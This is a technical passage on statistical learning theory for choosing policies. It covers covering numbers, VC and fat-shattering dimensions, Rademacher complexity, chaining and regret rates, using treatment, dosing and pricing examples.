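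Conversely, the entropy can be bounded by a fixed multiple of ln(1/δ) for all δ below ½ only if the VC dimension is finite. A class of VC dimension d shatters some set of d points, and at any Hamming radius below 1/d, each of the 2^d patterns on those points needs its own ball. Athey and Wager credit this equivalence to Pakes and Pollard.

Bounding the entropy directly is sometimes easier than finding the VC dimension. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2018) does this for decision trees, which sort patients by a series of questions such as "is she over 60?" The argument replaces the questions in a tree with similar ones from a finite library. A simple version goes as follows.

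A tree of depth 2 contains at most three different questions, one at the top and one on each branch. Suppose there are ten characteristics and we want a Hamming radius of 0.01. By the result for cutoffs, 400 cutoffs per characteristic are enough to approximate any question with an error on at most 0.25 per cent of the points, and three such errors add up to less than 1 per cent. The library then holds 4,000 questions, which make 4,000³ combinations, and each of the four groups at the bottom of the tree can be treated or not. That gives about 10^12 trees and an entropy of at most 27.7. Having 100 characteristics instead of ten raises the bound to 34.6. Keeping ten characteristics but increasing the depth to 3 raises it much more, to 68.5, because the tree then contains up to seven questions instead of three.

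### Policies with graded decisions

Many policies choose an amount instead of a yes or no. For example, a dose between 0 and 1 might depend on a characteristic x in [0,1] and never change by more than x does. Such functions are Lipschitz with constant 1. A counting method that goes back to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov covers them with zigzag paths. For ε = 0.1, the method splits [0,1] into ten cells, and each path starts at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and rises or falls by 0.1 in every cell.

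For any dose function, some path stays within 0.1 of it. At least one of the five starting points is within 0.1 of the function's initial value. If the path is within 0.1 of the function at the start of a cell, then at the end of the cell the function is within 0.2 of the path's old level. Moving the path 0.1 towards the function brings the gap back to at most 0.1. There are 5 × 2^10 = 5,120 paths, so the entropy is at most about 8.5. The paths cover the dose functions in uniform distance, so the same cover works for every sample.

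The exponent 10 is the number of cells, 1/ε. With k characteristics, the number of cells is of order ε^(−k), and so is the entropy. At ε = 0.1, there are 1,000 cells for three characteristics and ten billion for ten. Covering rougher functions also takes more balls. If the dose may change by as much as the change in x raised to a power α below 1, *Entropies of sets of functions of bounded variation* gives an entropy of order (1/ε)^(1/α) for one variable, which is ε^(−2) when α is ½.

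A policymaker may prefer to assume only that the decision moves in one direction, for example that a subsidy never falls as need rises. Such functions can jump, but their entropy in one variable is still of order 1/ε. The lower bound comes from dividing [0,1] into m equal intervals and letting the function equal either (j − 1)/m or j/m on the j-th one. Every choice of values gives a function that never falls, so there are 2^m such functions. Exponentially many of them differ pairwise on more than a quarter of the intervals, which puts them more than 1/(2m) apart. The entropy at that radius is therefore at least of order m.

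*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) attributes the matching upper bound to van der Vaart and Wellner (1996) and Gao and Wellner (2007). Their proofs use brackets, which are pairs of functions with one lying below the other. Any function between the two is within half the gap of their midpoint, so if narrow brackets together contain the whole class, their midpoints form a cover. The bound also holds on any n sample points. Whether a function is monotone on those points depends only on their order, so we can space them evenly over [0,1) and hold the function constant between them. The entropy is larger for functions of several variables, and *Entropy Estimate For High Dimensional Monotonic Functions* finds that its growth depends on the power to which the distance raises differences before averaging them.

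In root-mean-square distance on the worst sample, the entropies are at most of these orders:

| Class of functions | Metric entropy at radius ε | Source |
|---|---|---|
| K functions | ln K | One ball for each function |
| Yes-or-no rules with VC dimension d | d · log(1/ε) | Haussler's bound, in Athey and Wager |
| Decision trees of depth L on p characteristics | 2^L · (log(1/ε) + log p + L) | Athey and Wager |
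| Monotone functions of one variable, values in [0,1] | 1/ε | *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* |
| Lipschitz functions of k variables | ε^(−k) | Path counting, after Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov |
| All functions with values in [0,1], on n points | n, at a fixed ε | Rounding the value at each point |

The last row is also an upper bound on the others. Rounding every value to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 changes it by at most 0.1 and leaves at most 5^n patterns on n points, so any class with values in [0,1] has entropy at most 1.61n at ε = 0.1. For 1,000 patients the bound is 1,610, far below the ten billion cells in the Lipschitz calculation with ten characteristics.

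### From policies to payoffs

The table applies to any class of functions, but learning depends on the payoff class, and it is often easier to cover the policies. A cover of the policies carries over if the payoff is Lipschitz in the decision, meaning that a change of s in the decision never changes the payoff by more than a constant L times s. Policies within ε/L of each other then have payoffs within ε, so

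N(ε) for the payoff class ≤ N(ε/L) for the policy space.

Suppose each patient has an ideal dose v and the payoff from dose w is 1 − (w − v)², with both doses between 0 and 1. The slope is never steeper than 2, so L = 2. If every patient gets the same dose, ten doses cover the policy space at radius 0.05 and their payoffs cover the payoff class at radius 0.1. For policies with k parameters in a ball of radius r, the lecture notes *Packing and Covering Numbers* compare volumes to show that at most (1 + 2r/ε)^k balls of radius ε are needed. Replacing ε with ε/L shows that the entropy of the payoff class at radius ε is at most k · ln(1 + 2rL/ε).

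When the payoff jumps, policies with nearby parameters may not have similar payoffs. Suppose the clinic considers only cutoffs at every tenth of a degree. In one possible population, half the patients have a temperature of 38.02 and half 38.08, and antibiotics are right only for the warmer half. A cutoff of 38.05 is right for everyone, but every cutoff on the grid treats all of the patients or none, so it is right for only half. A finer grid fails in the same way on a population whose temperatures all lie between two neighbouring grid points. For any one population, the clinic can still cover the cutoffs with at most 100 balls, but the centres it needs depend on the population.

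A single grid can work if the clinic knows that patients do not bunch together. If no interval of length s contains more than a share Bs of patients, cutoffs within ε²/B of each other have payoffs within ε. Russell makes a similar assumption in his model of interdependent yes-or-no choices. He limits how much probability lies close to the threshold so that a tiny change in the model's parameters cannot abruptly change the predicted choices.

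Hamming distance requires no such assumptions, because it measures how often two policies disagree, not how far apart their parameters are. In the health service's trial, when two policies disagree about a patient with outcome y, their scores differ by 2y, which is at most 2. Their payoff distance is therefore at most twice the square root of their Hamming distance, so a Hamming radius of 0.0025 is small enough to guarantee a payoff radius of 0.1.

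This treats every disagreement as if it involved the highest possible score. Athey and Wager instead weight each patient by her squared score. They imagine a longer list that repeats each patient in proportion to her weight, so that the weighted share of disagreements among the original patients equals the unweighted share on the longer list. Haussler's bound holds for every list of points, including this one. The payoff radius then depends on the average squared score instead of the largest possible one.

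A grid of prices can give a seller low regret even when it does not cover the class of payoff functions at a small radius. Suppose buyers' values lie between 0 and 1 and the seller considers only multiples of 0.01. Rounding a price down to the grid loses at most 0.01 per buyer, because everyone who would pay the original price will also pay the lower one. If every buyer values the item at 0.505, for example, lowering the price from 0.505 to 0.50 loses only 0.005 per buyer, while raising it to 0.51 loses every sale. Now suppose half the buyers value the item at 0.503 and half at 0.507. A price of 0.505 sells to half of them, while every grid price sells to all or none, so its payoff differs from that of any grid price by at least 0.25 per buyer on average. The grid is therefore not a cover at any smaller radius, although a price of 0.50 earns almost twice as much as 0.505. A cover must closely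 match every policy's payoffs, but a seller who wants low regret only needs a price that earns nearly as much or more.

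## Why does slow entropy growth make a policy space learnable?

An infinite policy space is learnable if its payoff functions are bounded and the number of balls needed to cover them on a sample, called the covering number, grows slowly enough with the sample size. The argument extends the one for finite lists. In the health service's trial, the probability that any of K sample averages is off by more than c/2 is at most 2K · exp(−nc²/8). This probability still tends to zero when K grows with n, as long as ln K grows more slowly than n. For an infinite payoff class, the covering number replaces K.

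### The entropy growth condition

Let Nₙ(ε) be the largest covering number at radius ε that the payoff class has on any n sample points, in root-mean-square distance. A class of bounded payoff functions satisfies the entropy growth condition if, for every ε > 0,

ln Nₙ(ε) / n → 0 as n → ∞.

A common shorthand for this is ln Nₙ(ε) = o(n). Russell adapted the condition from a theorem in *Uniform and Universal Glivenko-Cantelli Classes* (Dudley, Giné and Zinn, 1991).

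The clinic's temperature cutoffs satisfy the condition because about 1/ε² balls cover them on a sample of any size. The space of all yes-or-no rules fails it because its entropy at ε = 0.1 is at least 0.63n.

The condition measures distance on samples because distance in the population can be misleading. Suppose each of the clinic's policies treats everyone except patients at finitely many exact temperatures. If temperature has a continuous distribution, every policy treats practically the whole population, so any two policies are at distance zero and a single ball covers them all. But for any sample of patients with different temperatures, some policy exempts exactly those who should have gone untreated. If antibiotics are right for half the population, this policy scores 1 on the sample, but its value is ½. The textbook *Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada* (2019)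 makes the general point that covers on the samples are enough to make sample averages reliable, while covers in the population distance are not.

### A second sample and random signs

A cover on the sample shows which policies earned similar payoffs on that sample, but regret depends on their values in the population. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, solved this problem by comparing the sample with a second one. The version of their argument below is shorter because it uses expectations.

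As before, Vₙ(γ) is the average payoff of γ in the sample. Let V′ₙ(γ) be its average payoff on n further observations from the same population. Nobody has to collect these observations, because they serve only in the proof. The expectation of V′ₙ(γ) is V(γ), so the gap Vₙ(γ) − V(γ) is the average of Vₙ(γ) − V′ₙ(γ) over all possible second samples. The largest of several averages never exceeds the average of the largest values, so

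E sup |Vₙ(γ) − V(γ)| ≤ E sup |Vₙ(γ) − V′ₙ(γ)|,

where "sup" stands for the largest value over all policies in Γ.

If f is the payoff function of γ, then Vₙ(γ) − V′ₙ(γ) is the average of the n differences f(zᵢ) − f(z′ᵢ), where zᵢ is the i-th observation in the first sample and z′ᵢ the i-th in the second. Both are independent draws from the same population, so swapping them leaves all probabilities unchanged. We can therefore toss a fair coin for each pair and swap the two observations if it lands tails. A swap reverses the sign of the difference, so the coin toss multiplies the difference by a random sign σᵢ, equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half each. This step is called symmetrisation. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used random rearrangements of all 2n observations for the same purpose.

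The average now splits into a part for the first sample and a part for the second, and the largest values of the two parts have the same expectation. Hence

E sup |Vₙ(γ) − V(γ)| ≤ 2R, where R = E sup |(1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ)|.

R, the Rademacher complexity of the payoff class, measures how strongly the payoffs of some policy in the class can correlate with random noise. Suppose 10,000 past patients each toss a coin, and we look for the policy whose total payoff differs most between the patients who got heads and those who got tails. If the class contains a single policy with payoffs between 0 and 1, R is at most 1/√n, or 0.01. If it contains all yes-or-no rules and every patient has a different temperature, some policy is right for everyone who got the more common result and wrong for everyone else. R is then just over 0.5, and adding patients will not bring it below 0.5.

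A small R guarantees low regret. The three-part split of regret from the finite case shows that regret is at most

(V(γ*) − Vₙ(γ*)) + (Vₙ(γ̂) − V(γ̂)),

where γ* is the best policy and γ̂ the one with the highest sample average. The first bracket has expectation zero, because γ* does not depend on the sample. The second is at most the largest gap over all policies. Expected regret is therefore at most 2R. If no policy attains the highest sample average, the learner can choose one that comes within 1/n of it, which adds at most 1/n to regret.

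### From the class to a finite cover

We still need to bound R. Suppose all payoffs lie between −B and B, and N balls of radius ε cover the payoff class on a fixed sample. Every payoff function f then lies within ε of some centre g. Replacing f by g changes the average of σᵢf(zᵢ) by at most the average of |f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ)|, which is at most ε because an average of absolute differences never exceeds the root-mean-square difference. We can therefore search over the N centres instead of infinitely many functions, with an error of at most ε.

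For one centre g, let S be the average of σᵢg(zᵢ), and let λ be any positive number. Averaging over the two values of σᵢ gives

E exp(λσᵢg(zᵢ)/n) = cosh(λg(zᵢ)/n) ≤ exp(λ²B²/(2n²)),

because cosh(u) never exceeds exp(u²/2). The signs are independent, so we can multiply n such bounds to get E exp(λS) ≤ exp(λ²B²/(2n)). The same bound holds for −S. The largest |S| over all centres is the largest of 2N quantities, namely S and −S for each centre. Its exponential is at most the sum of their exponentials, so

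E exp(λ · max |S|) ≤ 2N · exp(λ²B²/(2n)).

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E max |S| ≤ ln(2N)/λ + λB²/(2n). The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2n · ln(2N))/B. With the error ε from the cover added back, the result is

R ≤ ε + B · √(2 ln(2Nₙ(ε))/n).

We used the worst-case covering number Nₙ(ε), so the bound holds for every sample and hence for every population.

The bound also shows why entropy must grow more slowly than n. If ln Nₙ(ε) were n/1,000, the square-root term would stay at about 0.045 · B however large the sample. Under the entropy growth condition, that term tends to zero at any fixed ε, so R eventually falls below 2ε. Since this holds for every ε, R tends to zero.

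In these two steps, n must grow first and ε shrink afterwards. Suppose each policy sets a dose based on one patient characteristic, the dose never changes by more than the characteristic does, and the payoff is 1 minus the squared distance from the patient's ideal dose. With 10,000 patients, the path-counting cover bounds R by 0.24 at ε = 0.2 and by 0.13 at ε = 0.05. The bound then rises to 0.38 at ε = 0.002 and exceeds 1 at ε = 0.0002, because the cover has become too large for the sample. Larger samples make smaller radii useful. With a million patients, ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.027.

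Markov's inequality implies that regret is at most c with probability at least κ whenever 2R ≤ c(1 − κ). To ensure this, we set ε = c(1 − κ)/4 and choose n₀ large enough that the square-root term is also at most c(1 − κ)/4 for every n ≥ n₀. This n₀ depends on c, κ and the payoff class but not on the population, so the policy space is PAC learnable.

### Cutoffs and all yes-or-no rules with 10,000 patients

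For yes-or-no rules, we can build a cover with one ball for each pattern of payoffs on the sample. The radius can then be as small as we like, so we can drop the ε from the bound.

Temperature cutoffs produce at most n + 1 patterns on n patients. With 10,000 patients and payoffs between 0 and 1, R is at most √(2 · ln 20,002 / 10,000), or about 0.045. If the clinic chooses the cutoff with the best record, its expected regret is at most 0.09.

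The space of all yes-or-no rules produces up to 2^10,000 patterns, and the same formula gives a bound of 1.18, which is useless because R never exceeds 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A better proof would not help the clinic, because for this space every learning rule has an expected regret of at least ¼ on some population.

Markov's inequality is convenient for proving learnability but poor for planning a study. With cutoffs, a tolerance of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.95, it leads to a sample of about 22.6 million patients. Vapnik and Chervonenkis bounded the probability of a large gap directly. If m(2n) is the largest number of patterns that the class produces on 2n points, their inequality is

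P(sup |Vₙ(γ) − V(γ)| > t) ≤ 4 · m(2n) · exp(−nt²/8), for n ≥ 2/t².

For cutoffs, m(2n) is 2n + 1. If t is half the tolerance, a sample of about 223,000 patients is sufficient, which is a hundredth of the other figure.

### Uniform Glivenko-Cantelli classes

The proof above relies on showing that every sample average is reliable at once. Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved the first result of this kind in 1933. For any fixed number a, the share of a sample below a approaches the share of the population below a as the sample grows. They showed that the largest error over all values of a also tends to zero. Vapnik and Chervonenkis obtained this theorem as a special case, because the sets "everything below a" produce only n + 1 patterns on n points.

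Dudley and colleagues call a class of functions uniform Glivenko-Cantelli if, for every ε > 0, there is a sample size, the same for every distribution, beyond which the largest gap between a function's sample average and its expectation exceeds ε with probability less than ε. They proved that, under a mild measurability condition, a bounded class has this property exactly when it satisfies an entropy growth condition. Measurability is needed because the probability of a large gap may not be well defined when the class is uncountable. The entropy condition is therefore the weakest that any proof relying on uniform convergence can use, although some problems are learnable without it.

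If the required sample size may depend on the distribution, the class is only universal Glivenko-Cantelli. Dudley and colleagues give the example of all subsets of a countable set, which corresponds to all yes-or-no rules for patients of types 1, 2, 3 and so on. This class is universal but not uniform Glivenko-Cantelli.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's criterion for a single distribution explains the example. They took the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns on a random sample of size n, averaged it over samples and divided by n. This ratio always tends to a limit between 0 and 1, and the sample averages of yes-or-no functions converge uniformly for that distribution exactly when the limit is 0. When the limit is positive, the class shatters a fixed share of the points in a typical sample, however large the sample. With all yes-or-no rules on countably many types, the logarithm is the number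 of different types in the sample. For any one population, this number grows more slowly than n, because most new patients eventually belong to types already seen. But for any n, some population has so many equally common types that almost every patient in the sample belongs to a new one.

Some form of boundedness is also necessary. Dudley and colleagues proved that even a universal Glivenko-Cantelli class must be uniformly bounded once we subtract a suitable constant from each function. The payoffs of a seller who can set any price do not meet this condition, because their range has no limit.

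### The fat-shattering dimension

A class of yes-or-no rules is uniform Glivenko-Cantelli exactly when its VC dimension is finite. But a class with graded payoffs can be uniform Glivenko-Cantelli even if its pseudo-dimension is infinite. This is because the pseudo-dimension depends on whether payoffs are above or below their targets, however small the difference, while a learner with a positive tolerance can ignore small differences.

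The fat-shattering dimension, which Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced, ignores differences smaller than a chosen size. A class shatters a set of observations at scale s if we can assign each observation a target so that, for every subset, some function in the class is at least s above the targets on the subset and at least s below them on the rest. The dimension at scale s is the size of the largest set the class shatters at that scale. For yes-or-no functions, it equals the VC dimension at every scale up to ½.

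One example is the class of subsidy functions that take values between 0 and 1 and never fall as need rises. Suppose this class shatters several levels of need at scale s. Then for any two neighbouring levels, some function in the class is at least s above its target at the lower level and at least s below its target at the higher one. Since the function never falls, the second target must be at least 2s above the first. All targets lie between s and 1 − s, so there can be at most 1/(2s) of them. The fat-shattering dimension is 10 at scale 0.05 and 50 at scale 0.01, while the pseudo-dimension is infinite.

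*Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) contains another example, restated here in terms of patients. Suppose there are infinitely many types of patient, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A policy's payoff on type x can be anything from 0 to e^(−x), independently of its payoffs on other types. This gives as much freedom as the space of all yes-or-no rules, but the maximum payoff falls from 0.37 for type 1 to less than 0.0001 for type 10. At scale 0.01, only types 1 to 3 have a large enough range of payoffs to count, so the dimension is 3. At scale 0.001, it is 6. At any given tolerance, the learner can ignore all but finitely many types.

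Alon and colleagues proved that a bounded class is uniform Glivenko-Cantelli exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. To see why finiteness is necessary, suppose the dimension at scale s is infinite. Then for any sample size n, the class shatters a set of d points at that scale, with d far larger than n. Let the population be uniform on these points. Whatever sample we draw, some function in the class is at least s below the points' target values on the sample and at least s above them on all the other points. The average target in the sample equals the population average in expectation, so if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected gap between this function's population and sample averages is at least 2s − n/d. For any n, making d large brings this bound close to 2s.

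The definition also extends to forecasts of several outcomes, such as the chances that a patient recovers, relapses or dies. Dhanakshirur and Tewari (2026), in *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions*, compare the difference between two outcomes' probabilities with a target. They prove that a class of such forecasts is learnable exactly when the resulting dimension is finite at every scale, assuming that the true probabilities belong to the class and that the way errors are counted meets mild conditions. An equivalent test is whether the forecasts of each outcome's probability, taken separately, are learnable.

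### Why no growth rates lie in between

The entropy growth condition would allow entropy to grow like √n or n/ln n, but no class has entropy that grows at such a rate. For yes-or-no rules, the reason is Sauer's lemma. A class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

patterns on n points, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n.

The proof removes one point at a time. Each pattern on the first n − 1 points extends to the last point in one way or in two. The number of patterns on n points is therefore the number on n − 1 points plus the number of patterns that extend in both ways. The patterns of this last kind cannot shatter d points, because the class would then shatter those points together with the last one, which makes d + 1. If Φ(d, n) is the largest possible number of patterns, it follows that

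Φ(d, n) ≤ Φ(d, n − 1) + Φ(d − 1, n − 1).

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and it leads to the sum above.

For d = 1, the sum is n + 1, which the cutoffs attain. For d = 2 and 100 points, it is 5,051, which intervals attain, out of about 10^30 possible patterns. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published a slightly weaker version of the bound in 1971, a year before Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah. The 1971 version says that a class either produces 2^n patterns for every n or produces at most n^k + 1, where k is the smallest number of points that the class does not shatter. The logarithm of the number of patterns is therefore either proportional to n or at most of order ln n.

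A similar gap exists for real-valued functions. If the fat-shattering dimension is infinite at some scale s, the entropy grows in proportion to n. Take n points that the class shatters at scale s, which gives 2^n functions, one for each pattern of high and low values. Among these patterns are at least e^(0.13n) of which every two differ on more than a quarter of the points. Where two patterns differ, their functions are at least 2s apart, so the root-mean-square distance between the functions exceeds s. By the inequality between packing and covering numbers, covering the class at radius s/2 takes at least e^(0.13n) balls.

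If the dimension is finite at every scale, the entropy does not grow with n beyond a fixed limit at each radius. In 2003, Mendelson and Vershynin, in *Entropy and the Combinatorial Dimension*, proved that for functions with values between −1 and 1,

ln N(ε) ≤ K · d · ln(2/ε) for 0 < ε < 1,

on every sample and in every population. Here d is the fat-shattering dimension at a scale proportional to ε, and K is a constant that is the same for all classes. The sample size does not appear. So although the entropy growth condition only requires entropy to grow more slowly than n, every class that satisfies it has bounded entropy at each fixed radius.

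Mendelson and Vershynin's proof starts from M functions that lie pairwise more than ε apart. On at least one observation, the values of these functions are spread out enough to pick two groups whose values differ by at least a fixed fraction of ε. Splitting each group repeatedly in this way produces a tree with at least √M final groups. They then round the functions' values and count the pairs of a shattered set and its targets, and show that there are at least as many pairs as final groups. If the class shatters no more than d points, the number of possible pairs is limited, which limits M.

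The limit still depends on n. To remove this dependence, Mendelson and Vershynin pick a random subset of the observations, of size order ln(M)/ε⁴, on which the M functions remain more than ε/2 apart. They then do the counting on this subset, whose size does not depend on n.

The bound depends on the choice of distance. *Combinatorics of random processes and sections of convex bodies* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2006) considers a class in which the first policy treats only patients with x between ½ and 1, the second only those between ¼ and ½, the third only those between ⅛ and ¼, and so on. The intervals don't overlap, so the class cannot shatter even two points. But any two policies disagree completely about some patients, so their uniform distance is 1. On n patients, one from each of the first n intervals, the entropy in uniform distance is at least ln n. In root-mean-square distance, each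 policy is close to treating nobody when n is large, so one ball covers the whole class.

Alon and colleagues proved that, under the entropy growth condition, the entropy in uniform distance on n points is at most of order (ln n)². They conjectured that the true order is ln n. Rudelson and Vershynin came close to proving the conjecture by lowering the exponent from 2 to any number above 1.

### Conditions that are easier to check

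Checking the entropy growth condition directly means bounding a covering number on every possible sample. *A Retrospective Approximation Approach for Smooth Stochastic Optimization* (2021) describes the condition as a standard tool of empirical process theory, but uses a different one because it seems easier to verify in optimisation problems. Empirical process theory studies how sample averages behave across classes of functions. For policy spaces, several stronger conditions are often easier to check.

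The simplest condition that guarantees slow entropy growth is a finite VC dimension. Haussler's bound then limits the entropy at each radius, whatever the sample size, both for the clinic's payoffs and for the scores in the health service's trial. For graded payoffs, a finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale is enough. Proving this is often easier than bounding the entropy, because it only requires ruling out large sets with one particular pattern, not every large collection of functions that lie far apart.

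A third condition is a finite uniform entropy integral, which means that the area under √H(ε) is finite, where H(ε) is the largest entropy at radius ε over samples of every size. Because H(ε) can only rise as ε shrinks, an infinite value at one radius would make the area infinite. The condition therefore gives entropy at each radius a finite bound that does not depend on n, which is more than the growth condition requires. Classes with finite VC dimension satisfy this condition, and so do monotone functions of one variable, for which √H(ε) is of order 1/√ε.

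Pollard's manageability, which Russell also lists, is a similar condition. A single function of ε must bound the packing number on every sample, however we weight the observations, and the square root of that function's logarithm must have a finite integral. Econometricians often assume manageability when their observations do not all come from the same distribution.

A payoff class built from simpler classes can also satisfy the entropy growth condition. Suppose a policy's payoff is a health benefit minus a cost, and the classes of benefits and costs each satisfy the condition. If we cover both classes with balls of radius ε/2, then balls of radius ε centred at the differences between benefit centres and cost centres cover the payoff class. The number of balls is the product of the two covering numbers, so the entropies add, and their sum still grows more slowly than n. Some of these centres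 may lie outside the payoff class, but replacing them with payoffs in the class at most doubles the radius.

Some classes satisfy the entropy growth condition but have an infinite uniform entropy integral. Lipschitz functions of k variables have entropy of order ε^(−k), which is finite at every radius, but the area under √H(ε) is infinite when k is 2 or more. A class of doses that are Lipschitz functions of ten characteristics is therefore learnable, but the bound on R is useful only when n is much larger than the entropy. With the path-counting cover at ε = 0.1, guaranteeing even a modest regret would take many more than ten billion patients.

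## How fast does regret fall as data accumulate?

With n observations, the regret we can guarantee for a policy space of VC dimension d is of order √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as much data. For doses that depend on five characteristics, halving it can take 32 times as much. To get these rates from covering numbers, we have to combine covers at many radii, because the single cover that proves learnability gives a bound that falls too slowly.

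If the payoff class is covered at a single radius ε, its Rademacher complexity R is at most ε + B · √(2 ln(2N(ε))/n), where payoffs lie between −B and B. Expected regret is at most 2R. If the entropy ln N(ε) is of order ε^(−p), the second term is of order ε^(−p/2)/√n, and the two terms balance when ε is of order n^(−1/(p+2)). For monotone functions of one variable, p is 1, so the bound falls as n^(−1/3) and halving it takes eight times as much data.

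This calculation gives a looser bound than necessary because it allows every centre a separate error of order B/√n, however close the centres are. Two temperature cutoffs that disagree on 1 per cent of patients have payoffs 0.1 apart. The difference between their random-sign averages has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n, so a bound on one average needs only a small increase to cover the other.

### Chaining

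Richard Dudley's method of chaining uses this closeness by approaching each payoff function in smaller and smaller steps. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The constant function f₀ = ½ is then within ½ of every payoff function f. Now take covers at radii ε₁ = ¼, ε₂ = ⅛, ε₃ = 1/16 and so on, and let f_j be the centre closest to f in the j-th cover. After k covers,

f = f₀ + (f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f_k − f_{k−1}) + (f − f_k).

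We can bound how much each part contributes to R. Only overestimated averages can make a bad policy rank first, so we can drop the absolute value from the definition of R. The first part, f₀, is the same for every policy and contributes zero in expectation. The last part contributes at most ε_k.

Each step f_j − f_{j−1} has a root-mean-square size of at most ε_j + ε_{j−1} = 3ε_j, because both centres are close to f. There are at most N(ε_j)² such steps, one for each pair of centres. Massart's lemma, which has the same proof as the bound for a finite cover, states that the largest random-sign average among M functions of size at most r has an expectation of at most r · √(2 ln M/n). The j-th step therefore contributes at most 6ε_j · √(H(ε_j)/n), where H(ε) is the largest entropy at radius ε on any sample. Adding everything up gives

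R ≤ ε_k + (6/√n) · Σ ε_j √H(ε_j).

Small steps are numerous, but each is multiplied by its small size. Because H falls as the radius grows, each term in the sum is at most twice the area under √H between ε_j/2 and ε_j. This turns the sum into Dudley's entropy integral. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, use a version that stops at a small radius η:

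R ≤ 4η + (12/√n) · ∫ √H(ε) dε, with ε running from η to 1.

We can choose any η, including zero if the integral is finite. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) carries out the same steps, with halved radii and Massart's lemma, in a form a computer can check.

For the clinic's temperature cutoffs, at most 1/ε² balls cover the class, and the sum Σ ε_j √H(ε_j) is about 1.0, so R is at most about 6/√n, or 0.06 with 10,000 patients. Counting patterns gave a smaller bound, 0.045. Chaining removes the logarithm from the pattern-counting bound but has a larger constant, so it gives a tighter bound only once n exceeds about 30 million.

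Both bounds are far above the true figure. As the cutoff passes each patient in order of temperature, the random-sign total goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. R is therefore the average peak of an n-step random walk, divided by n, which is about 0.8/√n. With 10,000 patients, R is about 0.008, which limits expected regret to 0.016. Chaining is useful for finding how the bound changes with n, but it is a poor way to choose a sample size.

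### Rates for small and large classes

If the entropy is of order ε^(−p), a step at radius ε contributes an amount of order ε^(1−p/2)/√n. There are three cases.

When p is below 2, the contributions shrink with the radius, so the largest radii contribute most of the sum, which is of order 1/√n. When p equals 2, every radius contributes equally, and the sum includes about ln n radii down to η = 1/√n, so the bound is of order ln(n)/√n. When p is above 2, the smallest radii contribute most, and the integral down to zero is infinite. It is then best to stop at η = n^(−1/p), where the entropy has grown as large as the number of observations, and the bound is of order n^(−1/p).

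For VC classes, Haussler's bound implies that √H(ε) is of order √(d · ln(1/ε)), which has a finite integral. R is therefore of order √(d/n), without the extra logarithmic factor that comes from using a single cover.

| Payoff class | Bound from one radius | Bound from chaining | Data needed to halve the chaining bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension d | √(d · ln(n)/n) | √(d/n) | 4 times |
| Monotone functions of one variable (p = 1) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
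| Lipschitz functions of two variables (p = 2) | n^(−1/4) | ln(n)/√n | 5.6 times, starting from n = 10,000 |
| Lipschitz functions of five variables (p = 5) | n^(−1/7) | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |

The rates also hold when the functions in the table give doses and the payoff is Lipschitz in the dose, because the payoff class then has entropy of the same order as the class of dose functions. Smoothness can offset the number of variables. Rakhlin and colleagues note that functions of k variables with bounded derivatives of order m have p = k/m. Functions of five variables with bounded third derivatives therefore have p = 5/3, which is small enough for the n^(−1/2) rate.

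The factor 4 in front of η matters when we can control the entropy only down to a fixed radius. Suppose the fat-shattering dimension is d at scale γ/2 but infinite at smaller scales, so more data cannot bring the largest error of a sample average below γ. Ordinary chaining bounds this error only by a multiple of γ, because the covers are chosen separately and the steps between them can stay as long as 2η. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, choose the covers jointly so that the steps keep shrinking, which reduces the factor from 4 to 1. They prove that the error is at most γ + ε with a sample of order (d + ln(1/(1 − κ)))/ε², the same order as for yes-or-no rules.

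### Lower bounds from packings

To show that no learning rule can do better, we need many policies that differ substantially in value but are hard to distinguish using n observations. Patrice Assouad's method splits the problem into separate yes-or-no questions.

Suppose the clinic's policy space shatters d types of patient, all equally common. For each type, a coin toss decides whether antibiotics are right for a share ½ + s or ½ − s of its patients. A policy that chooses the worse action for a type loses 2s on average for each patient of that type. The clinic sees about n/d patients of each type, which is too few to bring the probability of choosing the worse action below about ¼ when s = ¼ · √(d/n). Expected regret is therefore at least about 2s × ¼, or ⅛ · √(d/n). The argument uses an s of this size because a larger s would make mistakes less likely and a smaller s would reduce the loss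 from each one.

For VC classes, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant. With cutoff policies and 10,000 patients, the best regret any learning rule can guarantee is between about 0.001 and 0.016. *Who should be treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017) proves that the n^(−1/2) rate is also optimal for choosing treatments from trial data. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (2026) shows that a Bayesian approach attains the same rate, up to a factor that can grow as slowly as we like.

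The slow rate for five characteristics can also be unavoidable. Suppose the payoff is the dose times an effect of +1 or −1, and the effect is observed for each past patient. There are 100,000 types of patient on a grid with ten values for each characteristic, 0.1 apart, grouped into 50,000 pairs of neighbours. In each pair, one type, chosen by coin toss, has an effect of +1 and the other has −1. A Lipschitz dose can differ by at most 0.1 between neighbours, so the best policy gives 0.55 to every type with a positive effect and 0.45 to the rest, which earns 0.05 per patient on average.

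A sample of 25,000 patients misses at least half the pairs, and any policy earns zero on average on the missed pairs. Expected regret is therefore at least 0.025. With n patients and 4n types, the same argument gives a lower bound of ¼ · (4n)^(−1/5), which matches the rate from chaining.

### Where regret falls faster than the largest error

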